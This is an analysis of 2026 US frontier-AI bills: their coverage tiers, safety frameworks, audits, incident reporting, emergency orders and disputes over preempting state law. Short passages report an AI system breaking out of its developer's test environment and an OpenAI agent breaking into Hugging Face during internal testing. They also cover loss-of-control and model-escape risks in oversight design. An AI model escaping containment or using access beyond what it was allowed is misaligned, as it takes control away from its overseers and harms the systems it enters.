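Most of the duties that companies and think tanks proposed appear in some form in one bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with two more members from each party. LegiScan's *US HB9925* records its referral to two House committees. An earlier bill, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act (H.R. 8094), also concerns disclosure but is mainly about training data and consumers.

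The FRONTIER Act's wording is usually closer to the state laws than to any company's draft, so it is hard to tell how much the companies' drafts contributed.

### Who the FRONTIER Act would cover

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three tiers, and each tier also has the duties of those below it.

- A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. It must publish a transparency report when it deploys a model, and report critical safety incidents.
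- A large frontier developer has also had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past 36 months. It must publish and follow a safety framework, hire an auditor every year and register with the Commerce Department.
- A very large frontier developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the same period. It must also hire a licensed independent verification organization (IVO).

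Because the middle tier requires both amounts, it leaves out some companies that Anthropic's June 2026 framework would include. One example is a hypothetical lab that has earned $40 million over three years, mostly from one research contract, has spent $4.5 billion on developing AI, and has used more than 10^26 operations to train its newest model.

Anthropic's proposal would cover a developer with over $500 million a year in AI revenue or over $1 billion a year in AI research and development. Dogwood spends an average of $1.5 billion a year, so it would need a published framework, a risk report every six months and an independent evaluator. Under the FRONTIER Act, Dogwood meets the spending threshold but falls $10 million short on revenue, so it is only a frontier developer and has no duty to write a framework or hire an auditor.

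Dogwood would still have to publish a transparency report when it released a model. But the report covers only risk assessments done under a developer's framework, and Dogwood would not need a framework. Its report could consist of a release date, a list of languages and a few lines on intended uses. If Dogwood did not release its models, it would not have to publish anything. Dean Ball left a revenue test out of his 2025 draft statute because of companies like Dogwood. King's proposal to make either threshold sufficient applies only to the top tier, so it would not cover Dogwood, but the same change to the middle tier would.

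Dogwood would have to report incidents, and the government could order it to stop using a model. If its revenue later passed $50 million, it would normally have 90 days to publish a framework.

### What developers would publish and report

Section 4(a) of the Act requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must cover nine subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could become catastrophic, how the developer decides whether to release a model or use it internally, and how it protects model weights. As in California's SB 53, the developer mostly has to describe how it handles these subjects.

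The bill could turn out stricter than SB 53 because a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says frameworks would have to meet these requirements. But section 4(a) doesn't mention them, and the penalties are for violating section 4. A developer that had described all nine subjects but ignored the requirements might therefore argue that it owed no penalty.

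An outside auditor would check every year whether the developer had followed its framework. The developer would have 30 days to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. The auditor must describe any material departure from the framework and the reasons for it, so the report would have to explain why Birch, the imaginary developer that promised six weeks of biology tests, stopped after two. Alder, which promised one afternoon of testing and did it, would pass the audit.

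Every frontier developer would publish a transparency report before or when deploying a new or substantially modified model. The report would cover basic facts, such as languages and restrictions on use, as well as the risk assessments, their results and how much outsiders took part. A developer could delay publication for a confidential deployment on security grounds if it sent the report to the Under Secretary.

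The Act forbids a developer from knowingly making false statements in this report or using it to create a false impression, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The ban doesn't cover statements made elsewhere, so Birch's chief executive would not break it by telling a newspaper that outside biologists had tested the model for six weeks. He might, however, break SB 53's broader ban on misleading statements about compliance.

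The rules on incidents are stricter than California's. A developer would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred. If there were an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. Theft of model weights and loss of control of a model count as incidents even if nobody is hurt.

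Incident reports under the FRONTIER Act would be confidential. In the sponsors' announcement, Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Rep. Erin Houchin referred to an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. She said such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". Under the bill, the developer would probably have had to report the incident to the Under Secretary, but the public might have learned of it only from a yearly report with the names removed. The bill also wouldn't require a developer to notify the organization whose systems its model had entered, a requirement OpenAI later proposed in California.

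Large developers would send the Under Secretary a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, by default every three months. Their registration would list their owners and contacts, and they would pay fees to cover the cost of running the register.

### How large the penalties could be

A developer that violated section 4 would face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a new violation. The US attorney general could sue for the penalty, and so could any state attorney general who had signed up to receive the reports. Anthropic's July 2025 outline includes a period for correcting a breach without penalty, but the bill does not.

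The maximum penalty is $1 million for each day of a violation, though a court could order less. If Cedar, the imaginary developer that publishes nothing, qualifies as large and leaves its framework unpublished for 90 days, it could owe $90 million for that failure alone. A company with billions in revenue could easily absorb that, but a lab that had earned $60 million over three years could lose all of it in two months. Zweifel-Keegan pointed out in *A view from DC* that the same penalty in an earlier draft was far above the $1 million to $3 million in the state laws.

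### When is a model safe enough?

The company drafts mostly require developers to test, disclose and submit to review. The FRONTIER Act also has a standard, "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", for judging whether a very large developer's precautions are good enough. A developer meets it if its precautions ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each.

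The most natural way to apply this is to compare two expected values:

probability of the benefits × their size > probability of a catastrophe × its size

Suppose a verifier expects Birch's new model to bring $20 billion in benefits over a year, but also thinks the model could help someone start an epidemic that would cost $200 billion, counting deaths and economic damage. The benefits exceed the expected harm as long as the chance of the epidemic is below 10%. At 5%, the expected harm is $10 billion, half the benefits, so the model passes, even though few people would accept a one-in-twenty chance of an epidemic from a commercial product.

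The test also depends on the total balance, not on what one more precaution would achieve. Read literally, it would not require Birch to install a $1 million filter that would halve the chance of the epidemic, because the model passes without it. A very useful model could be more dangerous than a less useful one and still pass. The definition also doesn't account for the fact that the people who would die in an epidemic may not be the ones who benefit from the model.

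Weighing a model's benefits against its risks has some merit. Regulators already do this with new medicines, and a rule that allowed no catastrophic risk might prohibit every frontier model. The larger problem is that nobody can estimate the benefits or the risks well, and the bill doesn't specify a method. Each verifier would propose its own method in its licence application, and the Under Secretary would have to find it adequate. Two licensed verifiers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model without either breaking a rule.

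A verifier would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would report at least every six months to the Under Secretary and the developer. Its work would include risks from models that the developer uses only internally. If it learned something that invalidated an earlier favourable finding, it would have seven days to file a new report.

The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified fell short of the standard, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This would give verifiers good reason to put their doubts in writing.

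The bill protects licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes, except where wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury. Ball's private governance plan instead offered legal protection to the developers that verifiers check.

### Emergency orders

Under the bill, the Commerce Secretary could order a frontier developer of any size to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a catastrophic risk that is "present or impending", which leaves the Secretary much discretion. A verifier that found such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours.

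The process has four steps:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time.
2. The developer has ten days to apply for a hearing. The Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of receiving the application, and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. The provisional order expires after 45 days at the latest.
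4. Before it expires, the Secretary can issue a final order based on a written finding. This lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding.

The deadlines are tight for the government too. If the developer applies on the tenth day and the hearing takes the full 30 days, the Secretary has only five days left to issue a final order. If the Secretary misses that deadline, the restriction ends, and the Secretary could issue a second provisional order only on materially different facts.

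Until the Secretary issued a final order, a developer could challenge a provisional one in court only on constitutional grounds. It might therefore have to withdraw a product for 45 days before a judge reviewed the evidence. Disobeying an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful disobedience could lead to ten years in prison.

The section would also be the only means by which any federal official, including the President, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could no longer use export controls to restrict a model, as they did with Anthropic's in June, if they acted substantially because of such a risk. They could still argue that they had acted for another reason, such as keeping the technology from a foreign government.

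### What changed between June and July

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June 2026. The draft had 269 pages, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), and much of it was about jobs, education, cybersecurity and research. The 74-page July bill keeps only the part on frontier models and has narrower limits on state law.

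| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who must have a framework | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue the year before | Those with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Who must hire an IVO | The same developers | Only those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Who checks compliance with the framework | The IVO | A separate auditor |
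| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Emergency orders | None | Issued by the Commerce Secretary |
| Employees who report violations | A ban on retaliation | No provision |
| Federal overseer | CAISI, with $100 million a year | New Under Secretary, with no sum stated |
| Expiry | After three years | None |

The June draft already included the benefit-and-risk test and would have applied it to every large developer. The July bill applies the test permanently, but to fewer companies.

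Changing the thresholds brings in some companies and excludes others. A developer with $100 million in sales last year and $2 billion in AI spending over three years would have been exempt from the framework duty in June but subject to it in July. One with $600 million in sales but only $900 million in AI spending over the same periods would have been subject to it in June but exempt in July. The change makes sense if heavy spending is a better sign of dangerous capabilities than sales are, which seems likely.

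The July bill drops the whistleblower section, which is harder to defend. The June draft would have let an employee who suffered retaliation recover twice her lost pay, and no contract could have waived her rights. The July bill requires Birch to follow its framework, so an engineer who reported that Birch had skipped its tests would be reporting a breach of federal law. But she would have to find an existing statute that protects people who make such reports. Anthropic's first proposal had the same weakness.

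### A bill about training data

H.R. 8094, the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would direct the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to set rules requiring companies to tell the public more about their models' training data and algorithms. Don Beyer, Mike Lawler and Sara Jacobs introduced the bill on 26 March. According to Jacobs (2026), the disclosures would cover the sources of the data, how the company trained the model, the model's capabilities, and whether the company collects data from users.

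Disclosures under H.R. 8094 would cover training data, which could help a novelist find out whether a model had learned from her books. The FRONTIER Act's transparency report doesn't cover training data, but it would be more useful for finding out whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent. LegisLetter's *H.R. 8094*, a summary on a bill-tracking site, also lists safety-test results and known risks among the disclosures in that earlier bill.

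The two bills also measure size differently. LegisLetter says H.R. 8094 applies to models with more than 10 million monthly users, while ConductAtlas mentions three thresholds, any one of which is enough. Counting users suits a law about consumers but could miss a dangerous model that only a few laboratories use. ConductAtlas adds that fully open-source models would be exempt, companies could comply by publishing system cards, and the FTC would enforce the rules under existing law, with no new penalties.

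The industry's part in this bill is better documented than its part in the FRONTIER Act. Beyer told Bloomberg Government that the sponsors had talked many times with the companies that make foundation models and had tried to "minimize objections". This shows that the sponsors consulted the companies, but not that any company wrote the text. Joshua Levine of the Foundation for American Innovation objected that the bill seemed designed more to create new grounds for suing AI companies than to increase transparency. His worry is plausible for training data because authors and publishers were already suing several developers over copyright.

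### Where the provisions came from

The clearest evidence of borrowing comes from DLA Piper, which found that the June draft's sections on transparency, audits and whistleblowers "borrow heavily" from the California and New York laws and from the Illinois bill, then awaiting the governor's signature. The firm also lists a dozen earlier bills whose text or provisions the sponsors incorporated. These include the AI Whistleblower Protection Act and a Senate bill that would give CAISI a basis in statute, but the sponsors had dropped the provisions from both by July.

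Rep. Lori Trahan's summary calls the three states' laws "closely related" to the FRONTIER Act because the bill's preemption clause targets them. The sponsors therefore knew these laws well. Neither the summary nor the announcement credits a company's draft. In the announcement, Rep. Scott Peters thanked "researchers, experts, and civil society advocates" for their input on the June draft.

| Provision in the FRONTIER Act | Closest earlier text | Evidence of a connection |
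|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | California's SB 53; Anthropic's July 2025 outline | DLA Piper finds borrowing from state law; only a likeness to Anthropic's text |
| Transparency report and ban on false statements | The same two | The same |
| Yearly compliance audit | Illinois's SB 315; OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint | Likeness, very close to Illinois |
| 72-hour incident reports | New York and Illinois laws | Likeness |
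| Summaries of internal use every three months | California's SB 53 | Likeness |
| Registration with details of owners | New York's RAISE Act | Likeness |
| At least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Ball's 2025 draft statute | Likeness |
| Licensed verifiers | Fathom's model legislation; Ball's private governance paper | Fathom says it developed the model |
| Emergency orders | Anthropic's June 2026 framework | Likeness, with large differences |

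Some similarities are close enough to make coincidence unlikely. The FRONTIER Act and the Illinois law have the same rules on auditors' financial interests and fees, and the same 30-day period for publishing the results. Ball's spending threshold matches the bill's in amount and period. But similar wording alone is not enough to establish whether the sponsors took these provisions from the earlier texts or both came from a common source.

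The June draft is dated 2 June, eight days before Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework. The draft already provided for verifiers' reports every six months and counted theft of model weights as an incident even if it caused no injury. These provisions can't have come from the published framework, though Anthropic may have discussed its ideas with the sponsors earlier.

The July additions could have come from the companies' June papers. OpenAI's blueprint separated a yearly compliance audit from a technical assessment of the models, and the July bill similarly separates the auditor from the verifier. Anthropic suggested temporary orders when catastrophe was imminent, with fast court review. The bill has both, but it would let the Commerce Secretary act on the government's own finding. In Anthropic's main option, an agency could act only on listed violations, such as a risk that the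 developer or its evaluator had already found.

The bill leaves out two of OpenAI's main ideas, that CAISI test models before release and that developers publish the government's findings. The bill's transparency report includes nearly all of the five basic facts that Andreessen Horowitz proposed, among them the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. But Andreessen Horowitz wanted only such facts, and the bill combines them with risk assessments that the firm objected to.

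Anthropic may have had more influence through California, since Amodei claimed credit for an early version of SB 53's exemption for smaller companies. If California's legislators took ideas from Anthropic and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors took them from California, Anthropic would have influenced the federal bill without anyone in Congress copying its text. But Newsom's expert group had recommended transparency a month before Anthropic published its outline, so Anthropic was not the only possible source.

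### The case for the bill and a case against

The Foundation for American Innovation's main argument for the FRONTIER Act is its flexibility. King argues that technical standards written into a statute today would soon be wrong, and might eventually regulate the wrong thing if the danger came from how customers adapt a model rather than from the model itself. Under the bill, verifiers could change their methods as the technology changed, and Congress could later replace a computing threshold without redesigning the rest of the system.

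King also thinks the tiers assign the work sensibly. He compares a compliance audit to a professor glancing at an essay to see whether the student answered the question, and a verifier's assessment to judging whether the argument is sound. The assessment takes much longer, so the bill reserves it for the richest developers. Most AI companies don't train frontier models and would have no duties. He still wants Congress to invest heavily in CAISI so that the government has its own expertise in measuring what models can do.

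This is a good reason to leave test methods out of the statute, but a weaker reason to leave out the level of acceptable risk, which is more a political choice than a technical one. Congress would be voting for a standard without knowing whether verifiers would accept a 5% chance of an epidemic or only a one-in-a-million chance.

One objection to the duties is that they could reveal a serious problem without requiring the developer to fix it. Suppose Birch is a very large developer, and its verifier, Heron, finds that Birch's protection against biological misuse is inadequate. Birch has 14 days to tell Heron what it has done or intends to do about Heron's recommendations. Heron then has seven days to say whether that is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, Birch must send the Under Secretary a summary that includes Heron's opinion and publish a redacted copy of the report.

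Birch would meet these deadlines even if it replied that it intended to do nothing. The bill would penalize a very large developer for specific breaches, such as denying its verifier access or lying in its response, but not for inadequate protection. The Secretary could issue an emergency order only if the risk were imminent. Bullock had found a similar gap in the June draft. Fathom supports the July bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix known weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

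Publicity might be enough to change Birch's mind. Customers, insurers and state attorneys general could learn that its own verifier considered its protections inadequate, and a victim's lawyer would find the report very useful. But Birch could redact details on security grounds, and it might worry more about a competitor's launch than about a lawsuit that may never come.

The Under Secretary might be able to close the gap by regulation. The bill calls for rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". If "corrective action" applies to developers, the Under Secretary could require Birch to make the repairs. But the phrase appears in a list of rules for licensing verifiers, so Birch's lawyers would argue that it applies only to verifiers.

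## How have Congress and the White House responded?

From August 2025 to early December 2026, the White House tried to remove state AI laws and asked developers to cooperate voluntarily on safety. Members of Congress wrote bills that would impose many of the duties in the companies' drafts, but they disagreed about how much state law to displace in return, and none of the bills became law. Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections and will take control in January 2027, which strengthens the lawmakers who want stricter state laws to remain in force.

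### Overriding state laws without Congress

After the Senate voted 99 to 1 against the moratorium on state AI laws, Republican leaders in the House tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill. They gave up in early December 2025, after members of both parties objected.

Trump acted alone a few days later with Executive Order 14365 of 11 December. He directed the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports. He also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving part of their federal broadband grants, and told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules.

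A president can't repeal a state law by order, so the task force would have to persuade judges that the Constitution or an existing federal statute already displaces it. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argued within days that Trump had no authority to eliminate state laws. The office of Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said that "only Congress can establish a national framework that preempts state laws", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu had said the same month that federal rules could displace state ones once Congress set a "reasonable standard".

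The administration could still pressure state legislators. In Utah, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia had proposed HB 286, a bill similar to California's SB 53. It would have required the largest frontier developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days, and it would have given whistleblowers a right to sue. On 12 February 2026, the White House wrote to the majority leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and thought it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had passed a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate.

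Much of HB 286 matched what Anthropic had proposed in July 2025 for federal or state use. The White House was therefore opposing roughly the kind of law a leading developer had asked for, and doing so in a Republican state. Fiefia's voters didn't seem to mind the bill. In June he beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%.

Colorado rewrote its broader AI Act in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits against it by xAI and the Justice Department. The new version relies on notices and, in EPIC's view, drops many important safety and testing requirements. Colorado had already postponed the original law in 2025, so the lawsuits were probably not the only reason for the rewrite.

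On 20 March, the White House published its four-page framework for legislation, calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard". EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". Broadband Breakfast reported a more positive response from Matt Schruers, head of the trade group CCIA, who said it underscored the urgency of American leadership in AI. In July, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement under which federal rules might already displace state laws like Colorado's where they conflict. EPIC replied that the FTC had no power to preempt state law.

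In an order of 2 June, Trump directed agencies to develop a voluntary review framework under which developers could give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the order does not authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. None of these measures required a developer to publish a safety framework or a test result.

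### The reception of the June draft

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act two days after that order. Their discussion draft combined duties for frontier developers with a three-year ban on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) observed that the draft itself does not distinguish between federalizing a state law and preempting it.

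Most of the opposition concerned this ban. Within hours, the co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI, including Lieu, said that the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). Lieu joined this criticism even though he had led the previous Congress's AI task force with Obernolte and had introduced a package of AI proposals with him in April. Republican Chip Roy, a staunch conservative from Texas, called federal preemption a "non-starter" (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, 2026).

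On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, warned in a letter that the tech industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court". The draft left states free to regulate how people use AI, but use can be hard to separate from development. For example, a state might forbid chatbots from encouraging self-harm. That rule applies to a product in use, but a developer could argue that it regulates development because the only way to comply is to retrain the model.

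Safety groups were divided on the rest of the draft. Brad Carson, ARI's president, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. His group had already started an advertising campaign on preemption in Massachusetts, Trahan's state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's focus on catastrophic risk and supported its independent verifiers, but thought it offered too little to justify preemption because states had done far more on child safety and consumer protection.

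The presidents of the American Federation of Teachers and a flight attendants' union gave the draft a "hard no", calling it a giveaway to the AI industry at workers' expense. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, said it traded away existing and future state protections "for nothing in return". State attorneys general could have enforced the federal duties, but the Washington Examiner reported that the federal government could have frozen a state's lawsuit by filing its own. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer group, worried that the federal government would not have enough staff to enforce the law.

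Two trade groups, BSA and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft. NetChoice, another industry group, objected to its "aggressive auditing regime", which it said could put trade secrets at risk.

Unlike most critics of the draft, NetChoice objected to the requirements for developers. Most of the others wanted to keep state laws, and some also wanted stronger federal requirements. The disclosure rules Anthropic and OpenAI had asked for were therefore among the less controversial parts of the draft. Public opinion was not much of an obstacle either. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey that Hendrix cites, 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

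### The FRONTIER Act and its competitors

The sponsors divided up the draft because, as a single bill, it would have gone to as many as eight House committees. They introduced the frontier part as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, with narrower limits on state law. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Daniel Parshall of the Canary Institute for AI Policy said that seven weeks from draft to bill was fast for Congress. In a release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, he credited the sponsors with "gaps closed, clocks tightened, and new teeth added". ARI agreed that the bill was better than the draft, but objected that it still preempted state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

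Lieu introduced a different bill the same day with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. Their AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful AI system after a serious incident. A company that defied an emergency order could owe up to $20 million a day. The act might not have covered the Hugging Face breach, which began in an internal test with a model OpenAI had not released. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing and applies only to systems a company offers to others.

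In November, Democrat Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey and Republican Mike Lawler of New York introduced the American AI Security Act, which would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a powerful model before releasing it. The agency would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to test whether the model could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying the model.

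Like OpenAI's June blueprint, this bill would have the government test models before release and would let a developer proceed if the government missed its deadline. But under OpenAI's plan, the developer could reject the government's recommendations and release the model. Gottheimer also disagrees with relying on private verifiers. He said outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews.

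The FRONTIER Act moved slowly. The House Science Committee approved the bills assigned to it in July, but by 17 September no part of the package had reached the House floor. That day, Obernolte told a conference he hoped that the Energy and Commerce Committee would hold a hearing on the Act in November and that the pieces could be combined for a vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). On 16 September, 107 House Democrats had asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a recess and hold a vote on AI safeguards.

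One of them, Sam Liccardo, who represents much of Silicon Valley, said Congress could move quickly on disclosure and third-party audits because large developers and safety advocates already supported both. The reactions to the June draft suggest he was right that both groups supported disclosure, but that quick progress was difficult because the sponsors had tied the disclosure duties to preemption.

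### What senators proposed

Senators' bills differed more from the companies' proposals than the FRONTIER Act did. In September 2025, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers of advanced AI systems to take part in an Energy Department testing programme before deploying those systems. The bill was much stricter than Anthropic's proposal from two months earlier, which left testing to the developer.

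Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, would add a duty of care. According to her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, developers would have to prevent and mitigate foreseeable harm to users and conduct regular risk assessments. Companies' drafts include risk assessments too, but mostly require a developer to keep its own promises. Alder, the imaginary developer that tests each model for one afternoon, could satisfy most of those drafts, but a court might decide that so little testing breached a duty of care.

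Blackburn's wording covers harm to users, though, and the victims of a nerve agent made with Alder's model would probably not be its users. The duty therefore seems better suited to a chatbot that injures a user than to most of the catastrophes in the frontier bills.

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, rejected disclosure as the starting point and introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. Representative Greg Casar introduced a House version the next day. The House bill would halt advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The bill generally defines advanced systems as those trained with at least 10^25 operations. Anthropic's June 2026 framework has the same number, but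 so does the European Union's AI Act, so the match is weak evidence of borrowing from Anthropic.

### The voluntary accord of September 2026

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board.

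Two of these ideas, outside audits and internal controls, also appear in the companies' own proposals. But the accord is voluntary, so a company could dismiss its auditor without breaking any law. Anthropic and OpenAI signed it even though both had argued that voluntary commitments were not enough. They could still call for a law, but the accord gave opponents of legislation a reason to say that the companies were already dealing with the problem.

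### After the November elections

Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In one exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the new majorities to press for rules on frontier models, but warns that divided government makes the rules' scope and timing uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

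Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, so Democrats would need four Republican senators to pass a disclosure law. If Trump vetoed it, they would need eleven Republican senators and about thirty Republican representatives to override him.

House Democrats elected Lieu chair of their caucus, their fourth-highest post, on 18 November, which will give him more say over which bills the House considers. He has said he would reject a bill that stopped states from exceeding federal standards, and he is drafting "a strong AI testing, auditing and disclosure bill" that would let them do so.

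Trahan took a similar step a day later, publishing a section-by-section summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that would set a floor for state laws. She said in an announcement reproduced by Targeted News Service that the full text would follow, but she had not released it by 29 November.

Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, write that Trahan would add to the duties in the bill. She would expand the reporting of safety incidents and require developers to disclose their work on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) and have it audited.

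OpenAI and Anthropic had both named this risk in their June 2026 texts, though that doesn't prove that Trahan took the idea from either company. Her requirements appear to be milder than what Amodei wanted by the end of the month. If a developer's AI systems did most of the work on its next model, Trahan's revision would require the developer to disclose information about this and submit to an audit. Amodei would also make the developer wait before using a more capable model in this way.

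The dispute over state law that had divided the parties in June now also divided the bill's two main sponsors. Obernolte had not agreed to Trahan's changes, and Politico reported that she might go ahead without him. She may not need him to pass a bill in the House next year, but losing the Republican who helped write it would make it harder to win over the Senate and the White House.

On the same day as Trahan's release, Representatives George Whitesides, Don Beyer and Nathaniel Moran launched a caucus that *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, 2026) calls the first in Congress focused on AI safety and innovation. The caucus will support bills and bring together developers, independent experts and officials to brief lawmakers when an AI system causes a security incident. Seven of its 26 founding members are Republicans, which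 Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, considered notable because the White House had firmly opposed regulation.

Beyer also joined Democrat Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah that day in publishing an outline for an AI safety law. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) presents the proposed law as broad. Beyer and Jacobs, who had sponsored the March bill on training data, were now turning to a wider set of risks.

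On 22 November, the National Governors Association published principles for AI legislation. The governors want the federal government to lead on national security and to avoid interfering too much with state laws. According to a post reproduced in Townhall's *Governors Admit They Don't Understand AI* (2026), the association's AI council, made up of two Democrats and two Republicans, also called for independent evaluations or audits of frontier models and for reports of serious incidents. Both measures are close to duties in the FRONTIER Act, and the governors calling for them have good reason to protect state authority.

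### Anthropic gives Congress a bill

Anthropic had meanwhile turned its June framework into a draft bill and shared it privately with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm note of 5 November, describes an early draft of the bill that keeps most of the framework's duties and puts the Commerce Department in charge. Developers would report major incidents to the department, and outside evaluators would have to register with it.

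The bill specifies how the government could stop a dangerous model, which the framework had left open. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C. to halt the model's release or use. It could do so only if there were a foreseeable, near-term risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people or of more than $1 billion in damage, and only if the risk came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend the model.

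Part of Anthropic's proposal resembles the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July. The bill has similar damage thresholds and also limits the government to one procedure. Both would give outside evaluators 72 hours to report an imminent risk. Anthropic may have borrowed from the bill, since it was introduced first.

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's bill differ on whether the government needs a judge's approval before ordering a model off the market. Suppose an evaluator warns the Commerce Department that a model already on sale could help a novice release a pathogen. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could order the developer to withdraw it immediately, and the developer might wait up to 45 days for a court to review the evidence. Under Anthropic's bill, the model would stay on sale until a judge approved the withdrawal. Anthropic's procedure is slower in a real emergency,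 but it protects developers better from a mistaken or political order. The company had some reason to worry about such orders after the administration used export controls against it in June.

Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. The July version of the FRONTIER Act restricted states in the same three areas, but Trahan was already rewriting that restriction.

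### Prospects for a vote in December

Obernolte said on 22 November that Congress could still pass a bipartisan measure before the end of the year, noting that major pieces of the package had already been through committee. Those pieces were bills on subjects such as research, however, and at the end of November the frontier bill had no agreed text on state law. Lieu also wanted his kill-switch bill to pass in December, but it was still in the Homeland Security Committee.

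Leaders of both parties did agree on chip exports. Johnson and Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries both supported adding restrictions on sales of advanced AI chips to the year-end defence bill. To pass a disclosure law in December, Congress would have needed Obernolte and Trahan to settle their differences within a few weeks. If Congress doesn't pass their bill before its term ends in early January, the bill will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

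## What would each draft do to stricter state laws?

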